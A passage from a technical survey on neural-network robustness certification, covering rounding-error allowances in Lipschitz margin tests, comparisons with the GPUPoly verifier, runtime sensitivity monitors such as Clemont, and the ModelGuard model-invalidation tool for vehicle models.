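Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz bound L_ij of the exact network and adds a bound on how much the rounded network can differ from the exact one. It starts from the standard model of floating-point error, in which each operation has a relative error of at most u. For float32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A sum of n products can be off by up to about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order the machine adds them in. A tiny extra term covers results very close to zero.

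Let D_ℓ be a bound on the distance between the rounded and exact outputs of layer ℓ, valid for every input within ε of x. The network receives its input exactly, so D₀ = 0, and each layer gives

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ.

The factor α_ℓ limits how much the layer can amplify the error it receives, and in float32 it is barely larger than the spectral norm. The term β_ℓ is the error the layer adds. It grows with the number of terms in each sum and with the norm of the vector entering the layer, which is at most ‖x‖ + ε at the input and is limited by the spectral norms and biases in later layers.

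The error model fails if a number overflows, that is, exceeds the largest value the format can hold (about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in float32). So before computing D_ℓ, the certifier checks that no product or sum in layer ℓ can overflow for any input within ε of x. This check uses only D_{ℓ−1}, so the argument is not circular.

At the last layer, the same reasoning bounds the error in the margin. Write m̂ for the margin the deployed network computes and m for the exact one. Let E_ctr bound the difference between them at x, and let E_ball bound it at every input within ε of x. For any such input y,

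m̂(y) ≥ m(y) − E_ball
≥ m(x) − L_ij · ε − E_ball
≥ m̂(x) − E_ctr − L_ij · ε − E_ball.

Only the middle step uses the Lipschitz bound, and it compares two exact margins, for which the bound holds. The output passes if, for every competing class,

m̂(x) > L_ij · ε + E_ctr + E_ball.

Suppose a network without biases has 3,072 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, the image has length 29, and ε is 0.141. Let L_ij, the hidden layer's spectral norm, and ‖w_j − w_i‖ all equal 1. The original test then requires a margin above 0.141.

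Errors in positive and negative terms may not cancel, so β₁ uses the spectral norm of W₁ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Suppose this norm is 4. A sum of 3,072 products has a relative error of at most about 0.000183, so the hidden vector can be off by up to 0.000183 × 4 × 29, or about 0.021. The last layer's sums are much shorter and add little error. E_ctr and E_ball are each about 0.0215, which raises the required margin to 0.184. An output with a margin of 0.2 passes both tests, while one with a margin of 0.16 passes only the original.

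The new test rejected every counterexample from the searches. It certified nothing at the standard radii on the deliberately altered networks. Unlike the original test, it needs the length of the input as well as the scores, so a monitor has to read both.

### The cost in certified images

Allowing for rounding errors lowers the share of certified test images from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, from 83.65% to 82.16% on Fashion MNIST, and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. A monitor that raises an alarm for every uncertified image would therefore do so on about four out of five ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

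The CIFAR-10 result is due to the length of the images relative to the radius ε, not to the size of the network. Murray trained a network with the same hidden layers on EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, and it lost only 1.16 percentage points. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while the Lipschitz term grows with ε. CIFAR-10 images are on average 207 times as long as ε, which makes the rounding allowance slightly larger, on average, than the Lipschitz term. EMNIST-ByClass images are on average only 35 times as long as ε.

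Much of this loss probably comes from a pessimistic bound. Murray's attack had found no counterexample for any of the CIFAR-10 images that lost their certificates, and D_ℓ assumes that the worst errors occur in every layer at once.

Before release, engineers can make E_ctr much smaller by replacing part of the worst-case bound with a measurement. They run the same weights on the same image in float32 and float64, then measure the distance between the two last hidden vectors. Adding the float64 network's worst-case error, which is tiny, gives a valid bound on the float32 error at that image. The measurement covers only the image itself, so it cannot replace E_ball. But the float64 run also gives the actual lengths of the vectors in each layer, which engineers can use to compute tighter limits for the whole region around the image.

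On CIFAR-10, verified robust accuracy was 35.95% in exact arithmetic and 16.96% with the full allowance for rounding error. Measuring the error at each image raised the second figure to 25.57%, and also using the measured lengths raised it to 27.52%. Murray intends these measurements for evaluating a network on a test set, where the extra run in float64 is not a problem.

None of this works for float16, a 16-bit format that saves memory and time. Its u is 2⁻¹¹, so a relative error of n · u reaches 1.5 for a sum of 3,072 products. The method certified no test images in float16, even though rounding does the most damage at low precision.

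### Spectral norms in 64-bit arithmetic

Murray's float64 version of Gram iteration cut the calculation of the spectral norms from hours to seconds, but it has to correct for rounding. When the program adds up n squares for a Frobenius norm, rounding can make the sum too low by a relative error of about n · u, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in float64. The program therefore divides the sum by a number slightly below 1 and rounds the square root upward. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has about 1.6 million weights, the correction is less than two parts in ten billion. The program also bounds the rounding error in each product MᵀM and adds it back.

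The program adds a tiny constant to the sum of squares to account for rounding errors in numbers close to zero. The constant also keeps the result above zero, so very small weights cannot produce the false bound of zero that Tobler and colleagues found in the earlier unverified program. If any float64 result overflows, the program does not issue a certificate.

The running time roughly quadruples when the layer width doubles. For a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, the calculation took 192 seconds.

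### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray compared the new test with ERAN's fastest component, GPUPoly, which Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. GPUPoly bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the previous layer and traces these bounds back to the input. It repeats this analysis for every image.

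GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change. Murray chose the pixel limit so that every change GPUPoly considers also lies within the Lipschitz test's radius, which makes GPUPoly's task easier. GPUPoly's own float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five networks, mainly because it also rounds GPUPoly's internal calculations to float32. Murray therefore ran GPUPoly's analysis in float64 and modified it to count most of the network's float32 rounding. Leaving out the rest favours GPUPoly. The table shows verified robust accuracy on the full test sets, with Murray's measurements included in the float32 margin test.

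| Network | Margin test, exact | Margin test, float32 | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly does better than the margin test in exact arithmetic but loses nearly all its certificates once it accounts for rounding. It adds an allowance for rounding error to each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up across the width and depth of the network. The margin test needs only one allowance per pair of classes. The margin test took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, excluding the time to compute the spectral norms, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre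 graphics card.

All five networks were trained to pass the Lipschitz test. This training favours Murray's method, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. The ranking also depends on the number format, since neither tool lost any certificates to rounding when the network itself ran in float64.

### The proof and the running program

Murray also proved the new margin test correct in Rocq. The proofs assume ten standard facts about the spectral norm, including that it exists, along with the usual axioms of Rocq's library. ChatGPT helped develop the theorems, and Claude Code translated them into about 9,000 lines of Rocq. Using AI does not weaken the proofs, because Rocq would reject a faulty step, but a person still has to confirm that the definitions and theorems have the intended meaning.

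Claude Code also wrote the Python certifier, which Murray audited. No proof covers this code, so a mistake like those in the earlier unverified program could go unnoticed. Murray compared the output of the certifier's exact-arithmetic part with that of the Dafny program, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Users must therefore choose between verified code whose proof assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic and unverified code based on a proof that accounts for rounding.

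The theory also assumes that the deployed network rounds in the standard way. Murray found that the machine-learning library TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off, so the experiments used other software. Murray worked out slightly larger error terms that cover this behaviour, but has not yet checked them in Rocq. The theory does not cover specialised chips or routines that merge several operations, which may round differently.

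One way to narrow the gap is to define the network inside a proof assistant, as George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) do in *TorchLean*. TorchLean uses the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it, in exact or float32 arithmetic. The proofs don't cover the fast routines for graphics cards, which TorchLean marks as unverified.

Another approach is to translate the network into C and apply general program verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic directly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems. Among the verifiers that gave no wrong answers in their basic configuration, the best solved 162. The largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest one Murray certified.

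## Measuring a network's sensitivity on the inputs it meets

A certifier that uses one Lipschitz bound for all inputs cannot show whether the network is unusually sensitive near the current input. A monitor can measure this local sensitivity during operation, either by comparing similar inputs or by examining the region around one input.

### Comparing each input with earlier ones

Gupta and colleagues' monitor, Clemont, stores every input with the model's output. When a new input arrives, it searches for stored inputs within a distance ε. If any of their outputs differs from the new output by more than δ, it raises an alarm and lists those earlier cases for a person to examine. Its speed does not depend on the size of the model.

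Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 by income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank expects the score to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 50. One earlier applicant, at (0.40, 0.30), scored 62, and another, at (0.70, 0.20), scored 60. A new applicant at (0.43, 0.34) scores 50. The distance to the applicant who scored 62 is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the bound allows a difference of 2.5 points. The actual difference is 12, so the monitor should raise an alarm. The applicant who scored 60 is about 0.30 away, where the bound allows 15 points, so the difference of 10 is within the bound.

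Clemont uses the fixed limits ε and δ instead of this ratio. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 50 × 0.1 = 5, it also raises an alarm here. If the closer applicant had scored 54, Clemont would not have raised an alarm, because the difference of 4 is below δ, even though the Lipschitz bound allows only 2.5. Fixed limits chosen this way raise an alarm only when the bound is violated, but they miss some violations. They also work for class labels, which have no Lipschitz constant because they jump at the boundary between two classes.

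An alarm proves that the model gave different outputs for two similar inputs. It doesn't show which output, if either, is wrong, and both may be right if a true class boundary runs between the inputs. As with any comparison of pairs, a lack of alarms doesn't confirm anything.

### Searching a growing history

The simplest search compares the new input with every stored one, so its running time grows with both the number of stored inputs and their length. Faster methods sort the history or divide it into a tree, but most assume that the history is fixed. Gupta and colleagues therefore designed Clemont to keep recent inputs in a short list, which it searches in full, and older ones in an index. When the list reaches a set length, Clemont moves its contents into the index and rebuilds the index.

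They also designed a method that needs no rebuilding. It divides the input space into boxes of width ε and records the occupied boxes in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure from hardware verification. If the new input's box and all adjacent boxes are empty, no stored input is close. If only its own box is occupied, every input in that box counts as close. Otherwise, Clemont compares the new input directly with the stored inputs in those boxes. The method works only if the distance between two inputs is defined as the largest difference in any single number.

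That distance also makes it easy to share the work among processors. Two inputs are close only if they are close in every number, so each processor can search some of the numbers, and Clemont keeps the stored inputs that all of them found. For ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 numbers each, using 16 threads cut the time for a tree search from 37.7 seconds per image to 0.62 seconds. The search still took 65 gigabytes of memory for a history of 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, the same change cut the time from 6.1 milliseconds to 1.9 milliseconds.

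The full search was fastest in every test on real models because the histories were short. To test long histories, Gupta and colleagues used 10.5 million physics records of 12 or 24 numbers each, with made-up outputs. The box method was fastest for the shorter records and large values of ε.

Clemont always finds the pairs that break its limits, so the experiments mainly show how often models produce such pairs. Gupta and colleagues took the best and worst image models from a public robustness ranking and tested them on streams that included deliberately altered images. The best model caused 79% fewer alarms than the worst on CIFAR-10 and 76% fewer on ImageNet, but only 8% fewer on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For models that judge people from a few recorded facts, the share of records that raised an alarm ranged from zero to 55%.

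### Why close neighbours are rare

The altered images mattered because without them few images would have had a close neighbour. For example, suppose there are 10,000 stored inputs, each made of d random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two inputs count as close if no number differs by more than 0.05. A stored input is within 0.05 of a new one in any single number with a probability of about 0.1, and in all d numbers with a probability of about 0.1ᵈ. The expected number of close neighbours is then about 100 when d is 2, one when d is 4, and 0.00000001 when d is 12.

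Euclidean distance has the same problem. For random inputs with d numbers, the typical distance is about √(d/6). CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers, so the typical distance is about 22.6, and almost no random pair would be closer than 21. Tobler and colleagues' certified distance for CIFAR-10 was 0.141.

Gupta and colleagues expect most new inputs to have no close neighbour in the history, even though real images are far from random and successive video frames can be very similar. Pair comparison therefore suits short records, repetitive streams, and cases where an attacker submits many slight variations of one input.

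Comparing images by content instead of by pixel can find more neighbours. Gupta and colleagues used a separate network, DINOv2, to summarise each image in 384 numbers and measured distances between the summaries. They then tested images with fog, frost and other corruptions, and for most kinds the alarm rate fell as severity increased. They suspect that a badly corrupted image moves so far from the original that the monitor no longer compares the two. An input unlike anything in the history raises no alarm, so pair comparison cannot detect OOD inputs.

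### Verifying the region around one input

A monitor that examines the region around the new input needs no history. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed using a verifier to measure each input's robustness radius, the largest η such that changing every pixel by up to η never changes the class. Dividing the margin by a global Lipschitz bound gives only a lower limit on this radius. Local verification also takes into account how steep the network is near the input.

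Liu and colleagues observed that correctly classified inputs had much larger radii, on average, than misclassified inputs and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to change the class. On most of their networks, the radii of correctly classified inputs also seemed to follow a normal distribution.

They computed the radius by binary search with ERAN, which can test whether an input is robust at a given η. The search starts with the range from 0 to 0.256 and tests the midpoint. If the input is robust there, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. About nine tests narrow the radius to within 0.001.

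On a network of only 100 neurons, an exact test took 11 seconds on average, and the repeated tests for each image took over a minute and a half in total. ERAN's faster mode instead passes through the layers a simple geometric shape that is large enough to contain every value the network could produce. If the chosen class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, the input is robust. Otherwise the test is inconclusive and the search treats the input as not robust, so the approximate radius never exceeds the exact one. Each of these tests took about a quarter of a second on the same network. Some of the approximate radii came out as zero, and the rest were 44% to 100% of the exact ones.

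The table shows average approximate radii for three networks, with ten images of each kind. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by one fixed step. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, and HopSkipJump does the same using only the network's decisions.

| Inputs | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
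| Correctly classified | 0.0227 | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Misclassified | 0.0056 | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM, step 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| FGSM, step 0.05 | 0.0066 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

A monitor can check whether the radius exceeds a threshold with one test, without computing the radius itself. On the convolutional MNIST network, a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 rejected 3 of 100 correctly classified images, 75 of 100 misclassified ones, and at least 95 of 100 adversarial examples from each attack.

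However, the network misclassified only 138 of the 10,000 test images. If the same rates held for the whole set, the monitor would reject about 104 of these errors and 296 correct outputs, so about a quarter of the rejected outputs would be errors. Accuracy would rise from 98.6% on all images to 99.6% on the accepted ones.

The method worked much worse on CIFAR-10, where FGSM examples had about the same radii as correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy of 74%. More accurate networks used layer types that verifiers could not handle at the time.

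Adversarial examples probably have small radii because the attacks stop just beyond the class boundary. On both MNIST networks, the larger FGSM step produced examples with larger radii. An attacker who knows about the monitor could therefore push the image further past the boundary, but the change would be more visible.

Liu and colleagues hoped to make this harder by also checking that the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. The evidence that the radii are normally distributed is weak. They report that 25 of 34 networks passed a test of normality, but only 22 of the probabilities they list exceed their stated cut-off of 0.05. Passing such a test with 100 images doesn't prove normality either. When they mixed valid and adversarial inputs at random, the combined check let some adversarial examples through, while a radius threshold of 0.014 alone had rejected them all,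 along with 13 of the 100 valid inputs.

Speed was the other obstacle. One test took 0.07 to 2.7 seconds on a desktop computer, depending on the network. Faster tools followed, including GPUPoly. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) instead bounds how fast the output can change as the input moves away from one given point. If a ReLU receives −1 at that point and can receive at most 1 in the surrounding region, its output rises by at most 1 while its input rises by 2, so its local constant is ½ instead of 1. If it can receive at most −0.2, its output stays at zero and the constant is 0.

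Avant and Morgansen combined this reasoning with each layer's weights and multiplied the results across layers. Their method can handle AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers, and its bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than the global product. The radius derived from such a bound is guaranteed, as it is in Liu and colleagues' approximate method.

### Does high sensitivity reveal an unfamiliar input?

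Liu and colleagues left out images that belong to none of the classes, so their results do not show whether the radius can detect such OOD inputs. It plausibly might, because training encourages a network's outputs to stay steady around the training data, but nothing constrains how fast they change elsewhere.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, PRO, starts with the network's confidence in its chosen class. It changes the image in several small steps, each intended to lower the confidence, and uses the lowest value it finds as the score. If two images start at 95%, and one falls to 93% while the other falls to 60%, PRO treats the second as more likely to be OOD. Each step requires another pass through the network and a gradient calculation.

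The table compares plain confidence with PRO on a standard CIFAR-10 network. False positive rates are measured at a true positive rate of 95%.

| OOD images | False positive rate, plain | False positive rate, PRO | AUROC, plain | AUROC, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1% | 38.2% | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.3% | 32.2% | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.8% | 22.3% | 0.915 | 0.924 |
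| Textures | 35.0% | 32.9% | 0.899 | 0.891 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 42.5% | 33.9% | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 23.6% | 28.7% | 0.926 | 0.910 |

PRO helped most with photographs similar to the training data. It made handwritten digits harder to detect, even though they look least like CIFAR-10, so sensitivity does not simply increase with unfamiliarity. PRO raised the average AUROC only from 0.898 to 0.901. The gains were larger on a network trained to withstand image corruptions, where PRO raised the average AUROC of a refined confidence score from 0.921 to 0.950.

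The benefit largely disappeared on harder tasks. With a standard CIFAR-100 network and similar OOD images, the false positive rate rose from 54.8% to 56.1%. On ImageNet, PRO raised the AUROC of some scores on similar OOD images but did little for very different ones, and other kinds of detectors did better. Chen and colleagues found that as the number of classes grows, small changes also lower the network's confidence on familiar images, which narrows the difference that PRO relies on.

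PRO measures the sensitivity of the network's confidence, which can differ from the sensitivity of its scores. With two classes and a margin m, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If a small change to the image lowers the margin by 1, the confidence falls from 99.995% to 99.988% when m was 10, but from 82% to 62% when m was 1.5. The network may be equally steep in both places, so PRO may partly be detecting small margins, which are common on OOD images, rather than a steeper network.

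Khromov and Singh added random noise to inputs to make them out-of-distribution and compared the greatest steepness of the network itself with and without the noise. It did not change significantly.

This result counts against the idea but doesn't refute it, because the experiment was small and comparing maxima can hide differences between typical inputs. The networks had one hidden layer, and the data were MNIST1D, a simplified set with 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. The only OOD inputs were ones with added noise. As an example of what maxima can hide, if three familiar inputs have steepness 2, 3 and 24 and three OOD inputs have 15, 20 and 24, the maxima are equal, but a score for each input would still separate most of them.

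Khromov and Singh also compared CIFAR-10 training images with adversarially altered versions. Across six networks, the alterations changed the maximum steepness by at most 6%, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Liu and colleagues believed that adversarial examples have small radii because they lie in steep regions. These figures suggest that small margins may explain much of why the radii are small, although this comparison too covers only maxima.

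The argument against using sensitivity as a signal is stronger for inputs far from the data. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(c · x) = c · f(x) for any positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to x and dividing by c shows that the Jacobian at c · x equals the Jacobian at x. An input scaled up by a factor of 1000 therefore has the same local steepness as the original. For example, the small two-output network multiplies any change by 10 at both (1, 0.5) and (1000, 500).

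Khromov and Singh's example with a two-dimensional input is consistent with this, since the greatest steepness stayed at 144.2 when they doubled the width of the region they searched. The steepest places lay near the boundaries between classes, where familiar but ambiguous inputs also lie. In a network with biases, the steepness also stops changing once an input moving outward enters the last linear region on its path.

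How sensitive a network is to OOD inputs also depends on its training. Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a network on both familiar and OOD examples and penalise steepness in its OOD score wherever the score is already right. Neighbouring inputs should then be classified the same way. They contrast this with an earlier method that makes the steepness at familiar and OOD inputs as different as possible. A sensitivity threshold that works for a network trained by the earlier method could fail on one trained by theirs, which is meant to have low sensitivity around OOD inputs.

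*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, a score that measures sensitivity to changes in the network's weights rather than its input. It calculates how far the network's output is from assigning every class equal probability, then how strongly changing the weights would affect that difference. These gradients tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so a low score suggests that an input is out-of-distribution.

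Recent detectors also measure sensitivity inside the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares how strongly successive layers respond to a change, in order to detect adversarial examples. The observed ratio between these responses can prove that a layer is sensitive but not that it is stable, as with pairs of inputs to a whole network.

*DUO* (2026) measures sensitivity in a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. It adds noise to an image, shifts the result slightly forward and backward in several random directions, and records how much the model's internal values change. From these changes it computes how strongly the model responds in its few most sensitive directions. DUO uses this as one of two scores; the other is the model's error in reconstructing the image.

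## ModelGuard: testing whether observations still fit a Lipschitz model

Engineers often model a machine with a neural network and use the model to show, before release, that the machine is safe. This evidence is valid only while the machine behaves like the model, and a damaged part can make the machine behave differently without making any single input look unusual. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that compares such a model with recent observations of the running machine.

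ModelGuard is a tool for model invalidation, the attempt to show that no admissible version of a model could have produced the observed data. Many earlier methods required the model to have a particular mathematical structure, such as linearity. ModelGuard requires only a Lipschitz constant for the model and a way to run it.

### When a trace fits the model

A trace is a short record of the inputs u sent to the machine and the outputs y that followed. The model G predicts the outputs from u and from a list x of unknown parameters, such as the machine's position at the start. Each parameter has a known range, and together the ranges form the parameter space X. The trace is consistent with the model if

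min over x in X of ‖G(x, u) − y‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance and ‖·‖ here means the largest difference in any single number. In other words, at least one parameter setting must reproduce every output to within ε.

Finding this minimum exactly is hard for a neural network, so ModelGuard tries random parameter settings. If one of them reproduces the trace, the search is over. If a setting x fails, the Lipschitz constant L shows that its neighbours fail too. Let d(x) = ‖G(x, u) − y‖ be the amount by which x misses. Moving from x to x′ changes the prediction by at most L · ‖x′ − x‖, so

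d(x′) ≥ d(x) − L · ‖x′ − x‖.

The right-hand side stays above ε as long as

‖x′ − x‖ < (d(x) − ε) / L.

One failed sample therefore rules out every setting within this radius. Carpenter and colleagues call this region the elimination neighbourhood. With this measure of distance, it is a box with sides twice the radius.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and a sample misses by 0.5. With L = 4 the radius is (0.5 − 0.1)/4 = 0.1, and with L = 64 it is 0.00625. The table shows how much of the space one such sample excludes if every parameter ranges from 0 to 1. It also shows how many such samples would cover the whole space if their boxes fit side by side without overlap.

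| Parameters | Excluded, L = 4 | Samples, L = 4 | Excluded, L = 64 | Samples, L = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 1.25% | 80 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 0.016% | 6,400 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 125 | 0.0002% | 512,000 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 625 | 0.000002% | 41 million |

Raising L by a factor of 16 multiplies the work by 16 for one parameter and by 65,536 for four. A loose bound, such as the product of spectral norms for a deep network, can therefore make the method impractical.

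### What the two labels mean

A "consistent" label is certain to be correct, because ModelGuard has found a parameter setting that reproduces the trace. The label doesn't depend on L. But it shows only that the model could have produced these outputs, and the machine may have produced them in some other way.

An "inconsistent" label means that no sample has fitted so far. ModelGuard gives the label a confidence equal to the share of the parameter space that the samples have excluded. If the excluded boxes cover 90% of the space, the confidence is 0.9.

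Samples that nearly fit have small boxes, so the remaining 10% tends to be where the model comes closest to the observations. Any setting that fits would also be there, so the 90% figure does not mean there is a 90% chance that the trace is inconsistent.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) presents a method with the opposite asymmetry. Instead of running a model, it uses noisy samples of a system's past behaviour and a Lipschitz constant for the system to calculate upper and lower limits on what the system can do next. If a new trace cannot fit between these limits, it does not match the system. A trace that fits may still come from a different system, because the limits also allow behaviour that the original system would never show. In a simulated swarm of three vehicles, the method never detected a wrong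 model in 20 trials with a small data set, but it detected the wrong model more often as the data set grew.

### Confidence without measuring the overlaps

The boxes around random samples overlap, and accounting for the overlap exactly takes up to K² comparisons for K samples. ModelGuard instead calculates a lower limit on the excluded share from the box sizes alone. The user chooses the acceptable probability that this limit is too high, called the overconfidence risk δ.

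Take any setting x that does not fit, and let r be its elimination radius. A sample at distance s from x must itself miss by at least d(x) − L · s, so its own radius is at least r − s. It excludes x whenever s is below r/2. Samples that close to x fill a box of side r, so with n parameters a random sample excludes x with a probability of at least

R(x) = rⁿ / (volume of X).

All K samples fail to exclude x with a probability of at most (1 − R(x))ᴷ. Averaged over the whole space, this limits the share that the samples can be expected to leave over. ModelGuard estimates the average from the samples x₁ to x_K themselves and reports the confidence

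γ = 1 − a · [ (1/K) · Σ (1 − R(x_k))ᴷ + c ],

where a = (1 − q)/(δ − q) and q = 2 · exp(−2Kc²).

The term c allows for sampling error in the average, and q limits the probability that this error exceeds c. The factor a turns an expected share into a limit that is rarely exceeded. For example, if the share left over averages 1%, it exceeds 10% at most one time in ten.

The value of c printed in the paper makes q equal to δ, so computing a would require dividing by zero. A slightly larger c avoids this. If δ is 0.1 and c makes q half of δ, then a is 19. With four parameters between 0 and 1, and every sample missing by 0.5 as before, a confidence of 0.9 then requires about 80,000 samples at L = 4, which take 0.4 seconds at 5 microseconds each. At L = 64, it requires about 3.4 billion samples, which take nearly five hours.

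The stated risk is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, the formula counts the whole box around x, even if part of it lies outside the parameter space, so it can overstate the coverage near the edges. Second, δ applies to a number of samples fixed in advance, but ModelGuard updates the confidence after every sample, so stopping as soon as the confidence is high enough may carry a larger risk than δ.

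### Three experiments

Carpenter and colleagues tested ModelGuard with neural-network models of three vehicles. The confidence in the table is the average over the traces labelled inconsistent.

| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle | Model racecar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| L | 3.47 | 64 | 64 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.1948 |
| Traces | 40 | 36 | 88 |
| Labelled consistent | 20 | 21 | 55 |
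| Confidence for the rest | above 0.9 | above 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Average time per sample | 2.2 µs | 4.8 µs | 10.6 µs |

In mountain car, a standard exercise, a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The unknown parameters are the car's position and velocity. Half of the traces contained added noise. ModelGuard labelled half of all the traces consistent, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether these were the traces without noise.

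The underwater vehicle was a detailed simulation, and it had a damaged fin in half of its 36 traces. Since ModelGuard labelled 21 traces consistent, at least three of the 18 traces with damage passed. These labels are correct by the definition of consistency, but an operator would want to know about a damaged fin. The model's four parameters have no physical meaning, so nobody can judge whether the setting that fits a trace is plausible. Some of the damage may also have had little effect during a short trace.

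The racecar traces came from a real vehicle, about a tenth the size of a racing car, that uses 21 laser rays to measure its distance from the walls of a hallway. The unknown parameters are its position and heading. Because some rays returned no measurement, Carpenter and colleagues ignored the four largest of the 21 differences in each trace. The exclusion argument still holds with this change, but a trace could still pass if an obstacle disturbed only four rays. Many traces reached a confidence above 0.9, but slow progress on the others lowered the average to 0.6.

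The paper compares ModelGuard with a search over a regular grid. The grid search eventually overtook ModelGuard on mountain car, where the search space is small, but made little progress on the other two problems.

### Using it while the vehicle moves

On a desktop computer, ModelGuard recognised consistent traces in less than half a second. Establishing with high confidence that a trace was inconsistent took too long to be useful during operation. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest treating a trace as probably inconsistent if the search finds no fit within a short time, and taking corrective action while it continues.

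The ModelGuard paper illustrates this with four runs of the racecar, two of which ended in a crash. An alarm triggered when more than two thirds of the checks in the previous second were inconsistent would have sounded three seconds before the car crashed. This alarm is hypothetical, since no monitor stopped the car, and four runs are too few to estimate how often such a rule would raise false alarms.

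An alarm of this kind also has no guarantee, because it relies on an unfinished search. In half a second the tool can try about 47,000 settings of the racecar model. Suppose the only settings that fit lie in a region 0.1 by 0.1 in position and 0.05 radians in heading. That region is about 1/93,000 of the parameter space, so the search would miss it about 60% of the time, and a normal trace would look inconsistent.

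Several of the same researchers later tested ModelGuard as a warning signal in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). They ran it on the latest six observations of a mountain car and the latest four of an underwater vehicle to check whether each vehicle still followed the model its safety proof relied on. The AUROC was 0.76 for the car and 0.68 for the underwater vehicle. ModelGuard's confidence values tended to be extreme, which made them hard to convert into realistic probabilities. After conversion, the probabilities still differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.16 for the car and 0.20 for the underwater vehicle.

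A second monitor estimated whether the vehicle's state lay in the range covered by the proof. Multiplying its confidence by ModelGuard's raised the AUROC for predicting unsafe runs from 0.67 to 0.78 for the car and from 0.66 to 0.82 for the underwater vehicle.

### A Lipschitz constant that the tool never tests

The user supplies L, and ModelGuard uses it without checking it. If L is too high, the search only takes longer. If it is too low, the boxes are too large and can exclude settings that fit.

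Suppose a model with one parameter between 0 and 1 predicts 0.5 everywhere except in a narrow dip around 0.53, where the prediction falls to 0 with a slope of 64. The observed output is 0 and the tolerance is 0.1, so the setting 0.53 fits exactly. If the user supplies L = 4, the predictions at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 each miss the observed output by 0.5, and each sample excludes every setting within 0.1 of it. Together they rule out almost the whole range, including the setting that fits.

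More random samples would soon expose this mistake, because 0.3% of the range fits. If four parameters each had to lie in an interval that narrow, only about one setting in ten billion would fit, and the false confidence would probably go unnoticed.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the model, not of the real vehicle, so engineers can calculate an upper bound on it for a neural network with known weights, or enforce one in training. Carpenter and colleagues appear to have enforced one, since L is 64 for two different networks. For any other kind of program, L may be little more than a guess.

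Even a calculated bound can be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues point users to LipSDP, which computes tighter bounds than the product of spectral norms. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) had found in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that the most accurate of LipSDP's three variants is wrong. Their counterexample is a network with two hidden neurons that approximates a cosine curve. Its true Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet this variant accepts any positive number as an upper bound. The other two variants don't have this problem.

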